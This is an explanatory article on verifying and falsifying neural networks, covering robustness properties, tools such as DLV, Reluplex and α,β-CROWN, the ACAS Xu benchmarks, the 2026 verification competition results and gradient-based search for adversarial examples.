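# Falsification and verification of neural networks, and what to do with the adversarial examples they find

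## What is the difference between verifying and falsifying a neural network?

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove that it behaves as intended on every input in a stated set. Falsifying it means searching for an input in that set on which it does not. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) dates the first system that could show a network's label to be constant across a whole neighbourhood of inputs to 2010, and its creators demonstrated it only on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. Interest in verification grew after researchers found in 2013 and 2014 that changes too slight for a person to notice could alter the answers of image classifiers with excellent test scores. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green once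 a single pixel changes colour.

### Networks, properties and regions

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, and returns another list, such as one score for each possible label. It computes the output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by coefficients (the weights), adds constants (the biases) and passes every result through a simple nonlinear function. In most benchmark networks that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a collection of labelled examples. After that the weights and biases stay fixed, and anyone who has them can compute the network's output for a given input, up to rounding error. But nobody has a readable rule that explains why the network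 produces the outputs it does.

A property, or specification, consists of a region of inputs and the outputs that are acceptable for them. A network satisfies the property if it produces an acceptable output for every input in the region. A counterexample is an input in the region for which the network produces an unacceptable output.

The most studied property is local robustness. It starts from one input x whose correct label y is known, and from a radius ε. The region contains every input x′ within distance ε of x, and the requirement is that the label stays put:

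for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the highest-scoring label of f(x′) is y.

A counterexample to local robustness is an adversarial example, a slightly changed input that the network classifies differently from the original. The double bars stand for a measure of distance, often the largest change to any single number in the list. With that measure, and with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1/255 lets each colour value of an ordinary digital image move up or down by one step. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 such values, so even this small region can hold up to 3^3072 images, a number with 1,466 digits, which is too many for any computer to try one by one.

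Regions can have shapes other than a small ball around a known input. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmarks of an annual contest between verification tools, several of which use such regions. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft and returns five scores, the lowest of which determines the advisory. The properties to be verified restrict these scores over whole ranges of the five inputs. Another network predicts the remaining life of an aircraft component, and its prediction must stay inside an expected band whenever its inputs lie in certain ranges. Some database networks must produce a larger output for the larger of two inputs.

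### A network small enough to check by hand

Two inputs, two ReLU units and one output are enough to show how verification and falsification come apart:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 − h2 + b

The units h1 and h2 match the first layer of a worked example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang, and b is a bias that can take different values. The region is the square where x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, and the property is y ≥ 0.

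With b = 0.5, the input (0.5, 0.25) gives h1 = 0.75, h2 = 0.25 and y = 0.75 − 0.25 + 0.5 = 1. The input passes, but this check covers only one point of the square.

If b = −0.1 instead, the same input gives y = 0.4 and still passes. But at (0.5, 0.01), h1 = 0.51 and h2 = 0.49, so y = 0.51 − 0.49 − 0.1 = −0.08. This counterexample proves the property false for this network, however many other inputs pass. The failing inputs form a thin strip, mostly along the edge where x2 is close to zero, and fill about 5% of the square. Twenty inputs drawn at random would all miss the strip about one time in three.

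Verification and falsification concern the same claim, that every input in the region is safe, but they need very different evidence. A single unsafe input refutes the claim. Proving it takes an argument that covers all the inputs at once, such as a calculation showing that y cannot fall below some number anywhere in the square. In the lecture *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, Kwiatkowska (2018) contrasted ruling out adversarial examples with searching for them, and remarked that the search is good for attacks but gives no guarantees. Goodfellow and Papernot make the same point about testing in general, quoting the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." A test that finds n failing inputs shows that at least n exist, but anyone who relies on the system wants to know that at most n exist.

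A falsifier still needs a precise definition of the input it is looking for. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) sets three conditions: the new input must belong to a set of admissible inputs, lie within a stated distance of the original, and change the network's behaviour in the way the searcher wants. The searcher can then look for the smallest change that alters the label, or for the worst error within a fixed distance. The paper treats showing that no such input exists as a separate problem.

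Verification and falsification results can bound the same quantity. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define the maximal safe radius of an input as the largest ε for which local robustness holds. A proof at some radius shows that the maximal safe radius is at least that large, and an adversarial example at some distance shows that it is smaller than that distance. If a negative y counts as a change of label in the example network with b = −0.1, the maximal safe radius at the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5), is 0.45. The counterexample (0.5, 0.01) is 0.49 away, measured by the larger of the two coordinate changes, so it gives an upper bound 0.04 above the actual radius.

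### Safe, counterexample, unknown

A tool that checks a property can report that the property holds ("safe"), produce a counterexample, or return "unknown". The third result is common because tools run out of time and many proof methods are approximate. A falsifier that finds no counterexample has to return "unknown" because it has checked only some of the inputs. A verifier that fails to complete its proof also has to return "unknown", since the network may be safe but the method too imprecise to prove it. Researchers call a verifier sound if every "safe" it returns is true, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns either "safe" or a counterexample.

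In practice, one program often does both verification and falsification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a deliberately minimal entry called SuperSimple. This program first searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then tries to prove the property by computing bounds on the outputs, and returns "unknown" if neither works.

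The competition's organisers write each specification as a description of a counterexample, meaning an input inside the region whose output is outside the allowed set. A tool that finds such an input answers "sat", for satisfiable, which means the network violates the property. "Unsat" means that no such input exists, so the property holds. Each instance combines a network, a property and a time limit, and the main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than about 94% of the time.

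When two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, because a violation can be checked directly. The counterexample is a list of numbers, so the organisers can run the network on it and look at the output. They can't confirm that no counterexample exists by running any single input.

Many of the results these tools produce are counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues report that in the main track of the 2025 contest, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082. This ratio reflects how people built the benchmarks and should not be read as a failure rate for networks in general. One benchmark consists entirely of properties with hidden counterexamples, and another leaves out most of the inputs for which a simple attack succeeds. Still, the tools find enough failing inputs that people need to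 decide what to do with them.

### Huang and colleagues' exhaustive search

An early paper by Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, presented DLV (Deep Learning Verification), a tool that verifies a network by exhaustively searching a region. If the search finds no change of label, the network is safe there. If it finds one, Huang and colleagues suggested either fine-tuning the network on the resulting adversarial example, which means training it a little further on selected data, or showing the example to a human tester, who judges whether it is a real fault and how much it matters.

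To search an infinite region exhaustively, a tool has to make the region finite. DLV does this by moving in steps. The user or the tool chooses a set of manipulations, each of which raises or lowers some of the numbers by a fixed amount. Starting from the original input, DLV applies the manipulations repeatedly, follows every branch until it leaves the region, and compares the label at each step with the original label. The team argued that steps suit images well because a stored pixel can take only 256 values per colour.

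A search that moves in steps can miss a failure, though. On the example network with b = −0.1, a search that starts at (0.5, 0.5) and changes one or both inputs by 0.2 at each step visits 25 points, with each input at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The lowest output among them is 0.1, so all 25 pass. The failing strip lies between the bottom row of points and the edge of the square, and another step down would cross the strip and leave the square.

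Huang and colleagues address this danger by defining a minimal manipulation, a step so small that any label found between its two ends also appears at one of them. They prove that if the whole region is safe, the search passes, whatever the steps. They also prove that if the search passes and the manipulations are minimal, the whole region is safe. This second result is the basis for DLV's guarantee of finding an adversarial example whenever one exists, so the guarantee holds only if the manipulations are minimal. The team concede that computing minimal manipulations "is not practical". They instead refine the steps, down to single units of pixel value if necessary, but they describe a full search in unit steps as impractical too.

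The paper's smallest experiment shows what happens without minimality. A network was trained to tell whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve, and DLV checked a square that extended one unit in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11). At the input layer, the search tested nine points. The label changed inside the square but not at any of those points, so the check passed. DLV then repeated the analysis in the first hidden layer, where a finer set of steps exposed the change. Working through the network layer by layer is the paper's main idea, but the method doesn't guarantee that this will always catch a change missed at the input layer.

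For large networks the team had to reduce the search further. DLV considers only the dimensions whose values lie furthest from the layer's average, and assumes that groups of them, called features, are independent of one another. On VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it classed one picture of a street sign as safe after considering 20,000 of the 3,211,264 dimensions in the second layer, or about 0.6%. Goodfellow and Papernot objected that such assumptions rule out an absolute guarantee, since an adversarial example could work through one of the units that the tool treated as irrelevant. That objection seems right, because at this scale a "safe" result from DLV covers only the directions it searched, much like a falsifier's failure to find an adversarial example.

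*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits two follow-up papers with showing that a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how fast the output can change as the input changes, can guarantee that the steps are minimal. As Kwiatkowska sketched the reasoning, this bound gives every input a small surrounding zone in which the label cannot change. If a grid is fine enough for those zones to cover the region, checking every grid point will not miss a failure.

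Huang and colleagues make a second assumption, that human observers would give every input in the region the same class. Without it, a change of label would not count as an error, because a picture halfway between a 4 and a 9 may deserve either label. The assumption is reasonable for very small changes to an image. Goodfellow and Papernot say it is why researchers use small regions, though they suspect that the true area of constant class is larger and less regular. Huang and colleagues also extend the assumption to hidden layers, where it is much harder to apply because each input is a list of activations (21,632 of them in the first layer of the digit classifier) that no observer has ever looked at. There the tool can choose the region by a numerical rule, without a person checking whether everything in it looks alike.

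The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the suggestion of a human tester. If everyone agrees on the class of every input in the region, each change of label that DLV finds is a mistake by definition, and the tester can only judge how serious it is. If the tester could reply that the altered picture does look like something else, they would be testing the assumption as well as the network.

Huang and colleagues tested the search itself. On 500 images of handwritten digits, DLV found an adversarial example for 98% when it could alter up to 450 dimensions of the first hidden layer. A rival attack that offers no guarantee reached 99%, with smaller changes on average. On German traffic signs, DLV needed about 20 minutes to alter a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30, but only seconds to alter a limit of 80 so that the network classified it as a limit of 30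 with 99% confidence. Huang and colleagues had suggested retraining networks on such images and showing them to testers, but they did not retrain any network to see whether it improved, and they did not report showing the images to testers. Kwiatkowska repeated both suggestions in the 2018 lecture, as the step to take when the search succeeds.

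## How does a verifier prove that a region is safe?

A search that moves in steps, like Huang and colleagues', can miss a failure that lies between two steps. Most current verifiers avoid this problem by analyzing the formulas that define the network instead of running it on sample points. In a ReLU network, each unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, returning zero. Wherever all the units keep the same states, the network is a single linear formula, and its lowest value over a square or a box is easy to find. But different inputs in a region can switch different units on and off, and n units allow up to 2^n combinations.

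A verifier can pass these combinations to a constraint solver, compute bounds that hold whichever units are on, or split the problem into smaller pieces until the bounds are tight enough for a proof. Most tools now combine all three methods.

### Writing the network as constraints

A constraint solver takes a list of equations and inequalities and looks for numbers that satisfy all of them. To check a property, the verifier describes a counterexample in this form and asks the solver to find one. For the two-unit example network with b = 0.5 and the property y ≥ 0, the description is:

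- 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 − h2 + 0.5
- y < 0

If no numbers satisfy all four lines, the property holds everywhere in the square.

Linear constraints are easy for a solver, which can use the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the field of optimisation. The second line is the obstacle, because ReLU is not linear. One remedy is mixed-integer programming, in which some variables may take only whole values. Each ReLU unit gets a switch s that must be 0 or 1. If z is the number that goes into the unit, h the number that comes out, and M a constant too large for either of them to reach, the constraints are:

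- h ≥ 0
- −M·(1 − s) ≤ z − h ≤ M·(1 − s)
- h ≤ M·s and z ≤ M·s

With s = 1, the second line forces h to equal z and the third has no effect, so the unit is on. With s = 0, the third line forces h to be zero and z to be zero or less, so the unit is off. A general-purpose solver can then search over the switches.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Each query had a solution, and each solver had four hours per query. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program given the mixed-integer encoding, answered three queries in about a second each and timed out on the other five. Its logs indicated that it timed out on the queries where it had to try cases. Of four solvers from automated logic, two answered two queries each and two answered none. The team's own program, Reluplex, answered all eight,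 the slowest in 93 seconds.

Reluplex extends the simplex method by postponing the choice of whether each unit is on or off. It uses one variable for a unit's input and another for its output, and lets the two temporarily violate the ReLU rule. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two ReLU units whose output equals its input for inputs between 0 and 1. The query asks for an input in that range that gives an output of at least 0.5. All variables start at zero, so the network's output is too low, and Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The network's output is the sum of the two units' outputs, so one of those has to rise to 0.5 as well. That unit now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which is impossible for a ReLU, so Reluplex raises the unit's input to 0.5. This sets the network's input to 0.5 and the other unit's input to −0.5, for which that unit's output of zero is correct.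 All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found an input that satisfies the query without having to fix either unit as on or off.

When repairs to the same unit keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into two branches, one with the unit on and one with it off. The team set the threshold at five repairs. On the aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for the program to work out the states of all the others from the bounds on their inputs.

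### Computing bounds on the output

Bound propagation computes a range that must contain the output for every input in the region, without searching for a solution. If the whole range is acceptable, the property holds.

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper bound on each number through the network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the rule for a weighted sum. The verifier computes the lower bound by multiplying each positive weight by its input's lower bound and each negative weight by its input's upper bound, then adding up the products and the bias. For the upper bound, it swaps the two input bounds.

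In the example network, x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, and x1 − x2 between −1 and 1. After the ReLU step, h1 lies between 0 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1. The output y = h1 − h2 + 0.5 therefore lies between 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. This range contains both acceptable and unacceptable values, so it doesn't prove that the region is safe or that it is unsafe.

No input in the square actually produces −0.5, because that would require both h1 = 0, which happens only at (0, 0), and h2 = 1, which happens only at (1, 0). The intervals don't capture the fact that both units depend on the same two inputs. In a deep network this imprecision builds up from layer to layer, and the final range can become too wide to be useful.

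A method called CROWN keeps more of that information by bounding the output with linear formulas in the original inputs. A unit whose input cannot change sign anywhere in the region needs no approximation. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, call such a unit stable. The first unit of the example is stable, since x1 + x2 is never negative in the square, so h1 = x1 + x2 exactly. The second is unstable. For an unstable unit with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, CROWN encloses the bent ReLU curve between two straight lines:

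λ·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. For the second unit, l = −1 and u = 1, so h2 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Substituting this into the formula for y gives

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + 0.5 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2.

The right-hand side is never negative in the square, so the property holds. The proof only just succeeds, because the bound falls to 0 at the corner (0, 0), where the actual output is 0.5. If b were 0.4, the bound would fall to −0.1 and the proof would fail, even though y would never drop below 0.4.

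α-CROWN improves the bounds by adjusting the slope λ separately for each unit, using the same kind of gradient calculation that trains networks. It can't rescue the example with b = 0.4, because the lower bound on y uses only the upper line for h2, and that line has no adjustable slope. In larger networks both lines usually matter, and good slopes can turn an "unknown" into a proof.

Some tools propagate geometric shapes instead of pairs of linear formulas. A box corresponds to a set of intervals, while a zonotope can have slanted sides, so it can represent two numbers rising and falling together. As Das and colleagues explain, the shape at each layer must enclose every value that the network can produce there. The methods are therefore sound, but they are incomplete because the shape can also contain unsafe values that no input produces.

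### Splitting until every piece is settled

If the bounds for the whole problem are too loose to give a definite answer, the verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones with tighter bounds. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a tree. The root is the original question, and each split fixes one more ReLU unit as on or off. If the bounds show that a branch contains no counterexample, the verifier closes it. If the verifier finds a counterexample, it can stop. Otherwise it picks another unit and splits again. The verifier has proved the property when it has closed every branch.

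The example network with b = 0.5 needs one split, on whether x1 ≥ x2:

- If x1 ≥ x2, the second unit is on and h2 = x1 − x2, so y = x1 + x2 − (x1 − x2) + 0.5 = 2·x2 + 0.5.
- If x1 < x2, the second unit is off and h2 = 0, so y = x1 + x2 + 0.5.

Neither formula can fall below 0.5, since x1 and x2 are never negative. The verifier can therefore close both branches, which proves that y ≥ 0.5 throughout the square. This is the best possible lower bound, because the network returns exactly 0.5 at (0, 0).

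The verifier could split the region instead. If it cuts the square into four equal squares and recomputes the simple interval bounds in each, it finds that y is at least 0 in the two lower squares and at least 1 in the two upper ones. That proves y ≥ 0 without any linear formulas, though it doesn't show that the lowest value is 0.5. Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them, as in the aircraft networks, which have five. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image would create 2^3072 pieces, so verifiers usually split on units for images.

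With b = −0.1, neither branch can close. Where x1 ≥ x2, the output is y = 2·x2 − 0.1, which equals −0.1 at (0.5, 0), so that point is a counterexample. The verifier can get this point directly from the formula because, once every unit in a branch has a fixed state, the formula is exact and an actual input attains its lowest value. Such a branch therefore either closes or yields a counterexample. There are finitely many combinations of unit states, so branch and bound on a ReLU network must eventually finish, at least in exact arithmetic. This is why Kaulen and colleagues can list the verifier PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks.

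An incomplete verifier never splits, so it stops earlier. When b = 0.4, CROWN's lower bound at (0, 0) is −0.1, but the network's actual output there is y = 0.4. The negative bound comes from the approximation and doesn't identify a failing input, so the verifier has to return "unknown". A complete verifier also returns "unknown" if it runs out of time with branches still open.

Difficult problems can produce an enormous number of branches, and running an optimisation program for each one is slow. β-CROWN, a later extension of CROWN, includes the split in the bound calculation. It adds a term, weighted by an adjustable number β, to account for the branch containing only inputs that switch the chosen unit on, or only inputs that switch it off. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a graphics processor can then compute bounds for thousands of branches in parallel, as large matrix multiplications.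 α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition in 2025 and 2026, combines this method with adjustable slopes. In 2025 its developers added a step that discards the parts of a branch that the verifier can already rule out. Kaulen and colleagues report that this cut problem size and running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

### Why the worst case is so slow

Katz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, and here you can check a counterexample by running the network once. But nobody has found a fast method for solving any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

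The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. The network has one input per letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes "not x" as 1 − x. For a clause whose three parts have values q1, q2 and q3, it computes

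c = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up the results for all n clauses. Its output can reach n only if some choice of letters satisfies every clause, so a verifier that could always settle this question quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

But network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the construction has to exclude. The expression Katz and colleagues give for this fails at x = 0.5, for example, where it equals zero, which their condition allows. Replacing it with x − ReLU(2x − 1) fixes the problem, so the theorem still holds. This new expression equals the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so requiring it to be at most zero leaves only those two values.

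In the worst case, each additional unit therefore doubles the work. One of the aircraft networks has 300 ReLU units and up to 2^300 combinations of states, a 91-digit number. Verifiers can still finish because most combinations never occur inside a small region. As the region grows, more units become unstable and proofs take longer. Katz and colleagues measured this by proving local robustness around one input of an aircraft network at five radii. The proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05, 4,344 seconds at 0.075 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1.

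An NP-complete problem can still have easy instances. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that its organisers built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 letters, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them.

### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

Researchers have used the ACAS Xu networks to compare verifiers since Katz and colleagues introduced them as a case study in 2017. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. An experimental replacement used 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

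The full system takes seven inputs. Five go into every network: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically, determine which network to use. There are five possible previous advisories and nine time steps, so there are 45 networks. Each network returns scores for "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

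Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that this cannot rule out faults in networks that accept a continuous range of inputs. They wrote ten properties to check instead. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both travelling at more than 950 feet per second. Reluplex proved that this holds throughout that region for all 42 networks the property applied to, in just under eight hours of computing.

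Other properties took much longer. One limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 networks in about four and a half days altogether, with 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four. It also timed out trying to prove that a single network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

Reluplex also found counterexamples. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow intruder. In 35 of the 36 networks tested, some inputs violated it. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the property was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, and if that was a turn, they may advise continuing it. Another counterexample revealed a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup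 table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the team said retraining would address it.

Nine years later, these problems are easy for the best tools. The competition pairs the ten properties with networks to make 186 instances, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The first 45 instances in the results appear to test the property that took Reluplex four and a half days, and PyRAT solved each in one to three seconds. Newer hardware explains part of this speedup, but splitting is still essential. SuperSimple, which computes bounds without splitting, completed only 54 of the 139 proofs.

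### Results of the 2026 competition

The whole 2026 competition was much more varied, with 24 benchmarks in its main track and networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Teams chose between cloud computers of equal cost, and most picked one with a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Whoever proposed a benchmark set its time limits, which ran from 20 seconds per instance for a sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for the largest network. Tools earned no bonus for finishing before the limit. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportionate share, so a benchmark with 12 instances counted as much as one with 1,080.

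Ladner and colleagues report these results for the four leading tools, out of 2,400 possible points and 3,373 instances:

| Tool | Score | Instances settled | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances. This is not directly comparable with its 2025 result, because that year's main track had only 16 benchmarks.

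An AI system wrote most of Vibecheck, which was new in 2026 and came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It combines established techniques, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and adjustable slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they describe as "maybe new". It finished well ahead of tools that research groups had developed over several years.

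A network's size was a poor guide to how hard it was to verify. The largest was VGG16, the image classifier that Huang and colleagues' tool could search only in part. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 properties, which cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the entire image. Two vision transformers, image classifiers built on the architecture behind large language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 properties within the 100-second limit. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the benchmark's designers had removed the instances that simple bounds could settle. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200. The organisers counted them as correct because no tool produced a counterexample.

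These transformers account for 77 of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to settle. Another 123 come from other image classifiers, including 22 from a benchmark whose designer chose mostly instances that verifiers are slow to solve. One benchmark uses traffic-sign networks whose weights are almost all either +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the benchmark's 45 properties, but no tool proved any of the remaining nine.

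### Larger networks and repeated questions

Verifying larger networks takes more memory as well as more time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that standard bound-propagation programs must fit all the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one graphics processor. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units requires about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. They adapted two techniques from the training of large models to split the memory use across two processors.

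Dividing both the weights and the calculations across processors nearly halved peak memory, but it forced the program to use interval bounds for some of the intermediate layers. The results remained sound but became much looser in deep networks. The bounds moved by more than 700 in a network with six hidden layers, compared with about 5 in one with four. Dividing only the weights, and reassembling each layer's weights just before using them, gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. This method helps less during branch and bound, where the adjustable slopes for individual units take up more memory than the weights.

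A verifier can also save time by reusing earlier work. For example, finding the largest safe radius around an input means running nearly the same check repeatedly with different values of ε. Elsaleh and colleagues store the combinations of on and off states that a verifier has already ruled out. If no input in a region can produce a combination, no input in a smaller part of that region can either, so the verifier can skip that combination when it checks the smaller region. In their experiments, this made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

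Das and colleagues studied how a verifier can reuse parts of earlier proofs. Suppose a verifier has shown that every set of values inside some box at a middle layer leads to a safe output. If a later query produces only values inside that box, the verifier needn't analyse the remaining layers. The box has to be large enough to cover many queries but small enough to prove safe, which is difficult when different queries leave different units unstable. For some networks, they found that reuse was very unlikely to save time. Their method, which decides when and where to try reuse, was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier way of reusing boxes. Gains of this size are useful to anyone who runs thousands of queries, but they do little to offset a search that can double in size with every unit.

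### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the inputs in the region and the requirement in the property, and the regions that verifiers can handle are often very small. In one benchmark from the 2026 competition, a robot's camera moves slightly while the network identifies an object. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, which a robot driving across a room would exceed immediately.

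A verifier also has to prove local robustness separately for each input. Katz and colleagues describe a global version, which requires that any two nearby inputs produce similar outputs. Checking it involves comparing two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLU units, and the inputs are no longer restricted to a small region. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

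For text, even choosing the region is difficult. In the competition's sentence benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark's designers reduce to 30 numbers. They take several rewordings of a sentence, find the smallest box that contains all of their lists, and ask whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label. A proof covers the classifier but not the language model, and a new rewording could fall outside the box.

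The aircraft networks have very few inputs, and their properties cover wide ranges of speed and distance. But a proof about the advisory in a given situation does not show what happens once the aircraft starts to turn, the intruder moves and the system issues its next advisory. Katz and colleagues left verifying that following the networks' advice prevents collisions to future work.

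## How does a falsifier search, and what does an unsuccessful search show?

A falsifier runs the network on one input after another, and each run takes the same amount of computation no matter how many combinations of ReLU states the region contains. Falsifiers can therefore work on networks far too large to verify. They differ mainly in how they choose the next input to try.

### Random sampling

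The simplest falsifier draws inputs at random from the region. In the two-unit example network with b = −0.1, about 5.1% of the square violates the property y ≥ 0, so ten random tests have a 59% chance (0.949^10) of all passing. It takes 57 tests to have a 95% chance of finding a violation.

Random sampling becomes much weaker as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, with weights of equal size. If every number moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 55 (the square root of 3,072) times the effect of changing one number. If every number instead moves by ε in the direction that lowers the score, nothing cancels, and the shift is 3,072 times that effect. A network can therefore withstand large random changes and still fail on a carefully chosen change of the same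 size.

### Following the gradient

Projected gradient descent (PGD) calculates the harmful direction from the gradient, a list of slopes that each describe how fast the output changes as one input number changes. Training uses gradients to adjust weights, and the same calculation can produce slopes for the inputs with as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network.

PGD needs a single number to push down. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, use the margin F(x), which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. An input with a margin of zero or less is a counterexample. Each step of PGD then applies the rule

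x ← P(x − α · sign(∇F(x))).

Here ∇F(x) is the gradient, "sign" keeps only the direction of each slope, and α is the step size. The projection P resets any number outside the region to the nearest allowed value.

In the example network, F is the output y. At (0.6, 0.4) the output is 0.7 and both units are on, so y = 2·x2 − 0.1. The slope is 0 for x1 and 2 for x2, so PGD with steps of 0.2 leaves x1 unchanged and lowers x2. The first step reaches (0.6, 0.2), where y = 0.3, and the second reaches (0.6, 0), where y = −0.1, which is a counterexample.

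From (0.4, 0.6) both slopes are 1, so PGD moves to (0.2, 0.4) and then to (0, 0.2). The next step would end at (−0.2, 0), outside the square, so the projection moves the point to (0, 0), where y = −0.1.

Every starting point in this square leads to a failure, but larger networks often have dips where every small step raises the margin, though the margin is lower elsewhere. PGD programs therefore restart from many random points in the region. Kaulen and colleagues report that the designers of the verification competition's vision-transformer benchmark used 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each to remove images with adversarial examples.

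### Properties other than robustness

Most attack programs look only for a change of label. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (2021), show how to use these programs on other properties by adding layers to the network. Their main example is DroNet, which steers a small drone. It takes a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels and returns a steering angle S and a probability of collision P. The property is that whenever P is at most 0.1, S is within 5 degrees of straight ahead.

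An input can violate this property by steering too far in either direction, so the method creates two search problems. For a steering angle below −5 degrees, the added layers compute

ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(S + 5).

The first term is zero when the collision probability is low enough for the property to apply, and the second is zero when the angle is less than −5 degrees. (The method excludes exactly −5 by shifting the threshold by the smallest representable amount.) The sum therefore measures how far an input is from a violation. The modified network compares the sum with a constant zero as if they were the scores of two labels, so an ordinary attack can try to change the label.

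The translation preserves the answer, so verifiers can use it too. But Shriver and colleagues report that existing verifiers either failed to run on DroNet or could not finish in a reasonable time.

### Searching without gradients

A black-box falsifier searches using only the network's outputs. This is necessary when the weights are secret, and useful when the gradient is misleading or the inputs can take only discrete values such as 0 and 1.

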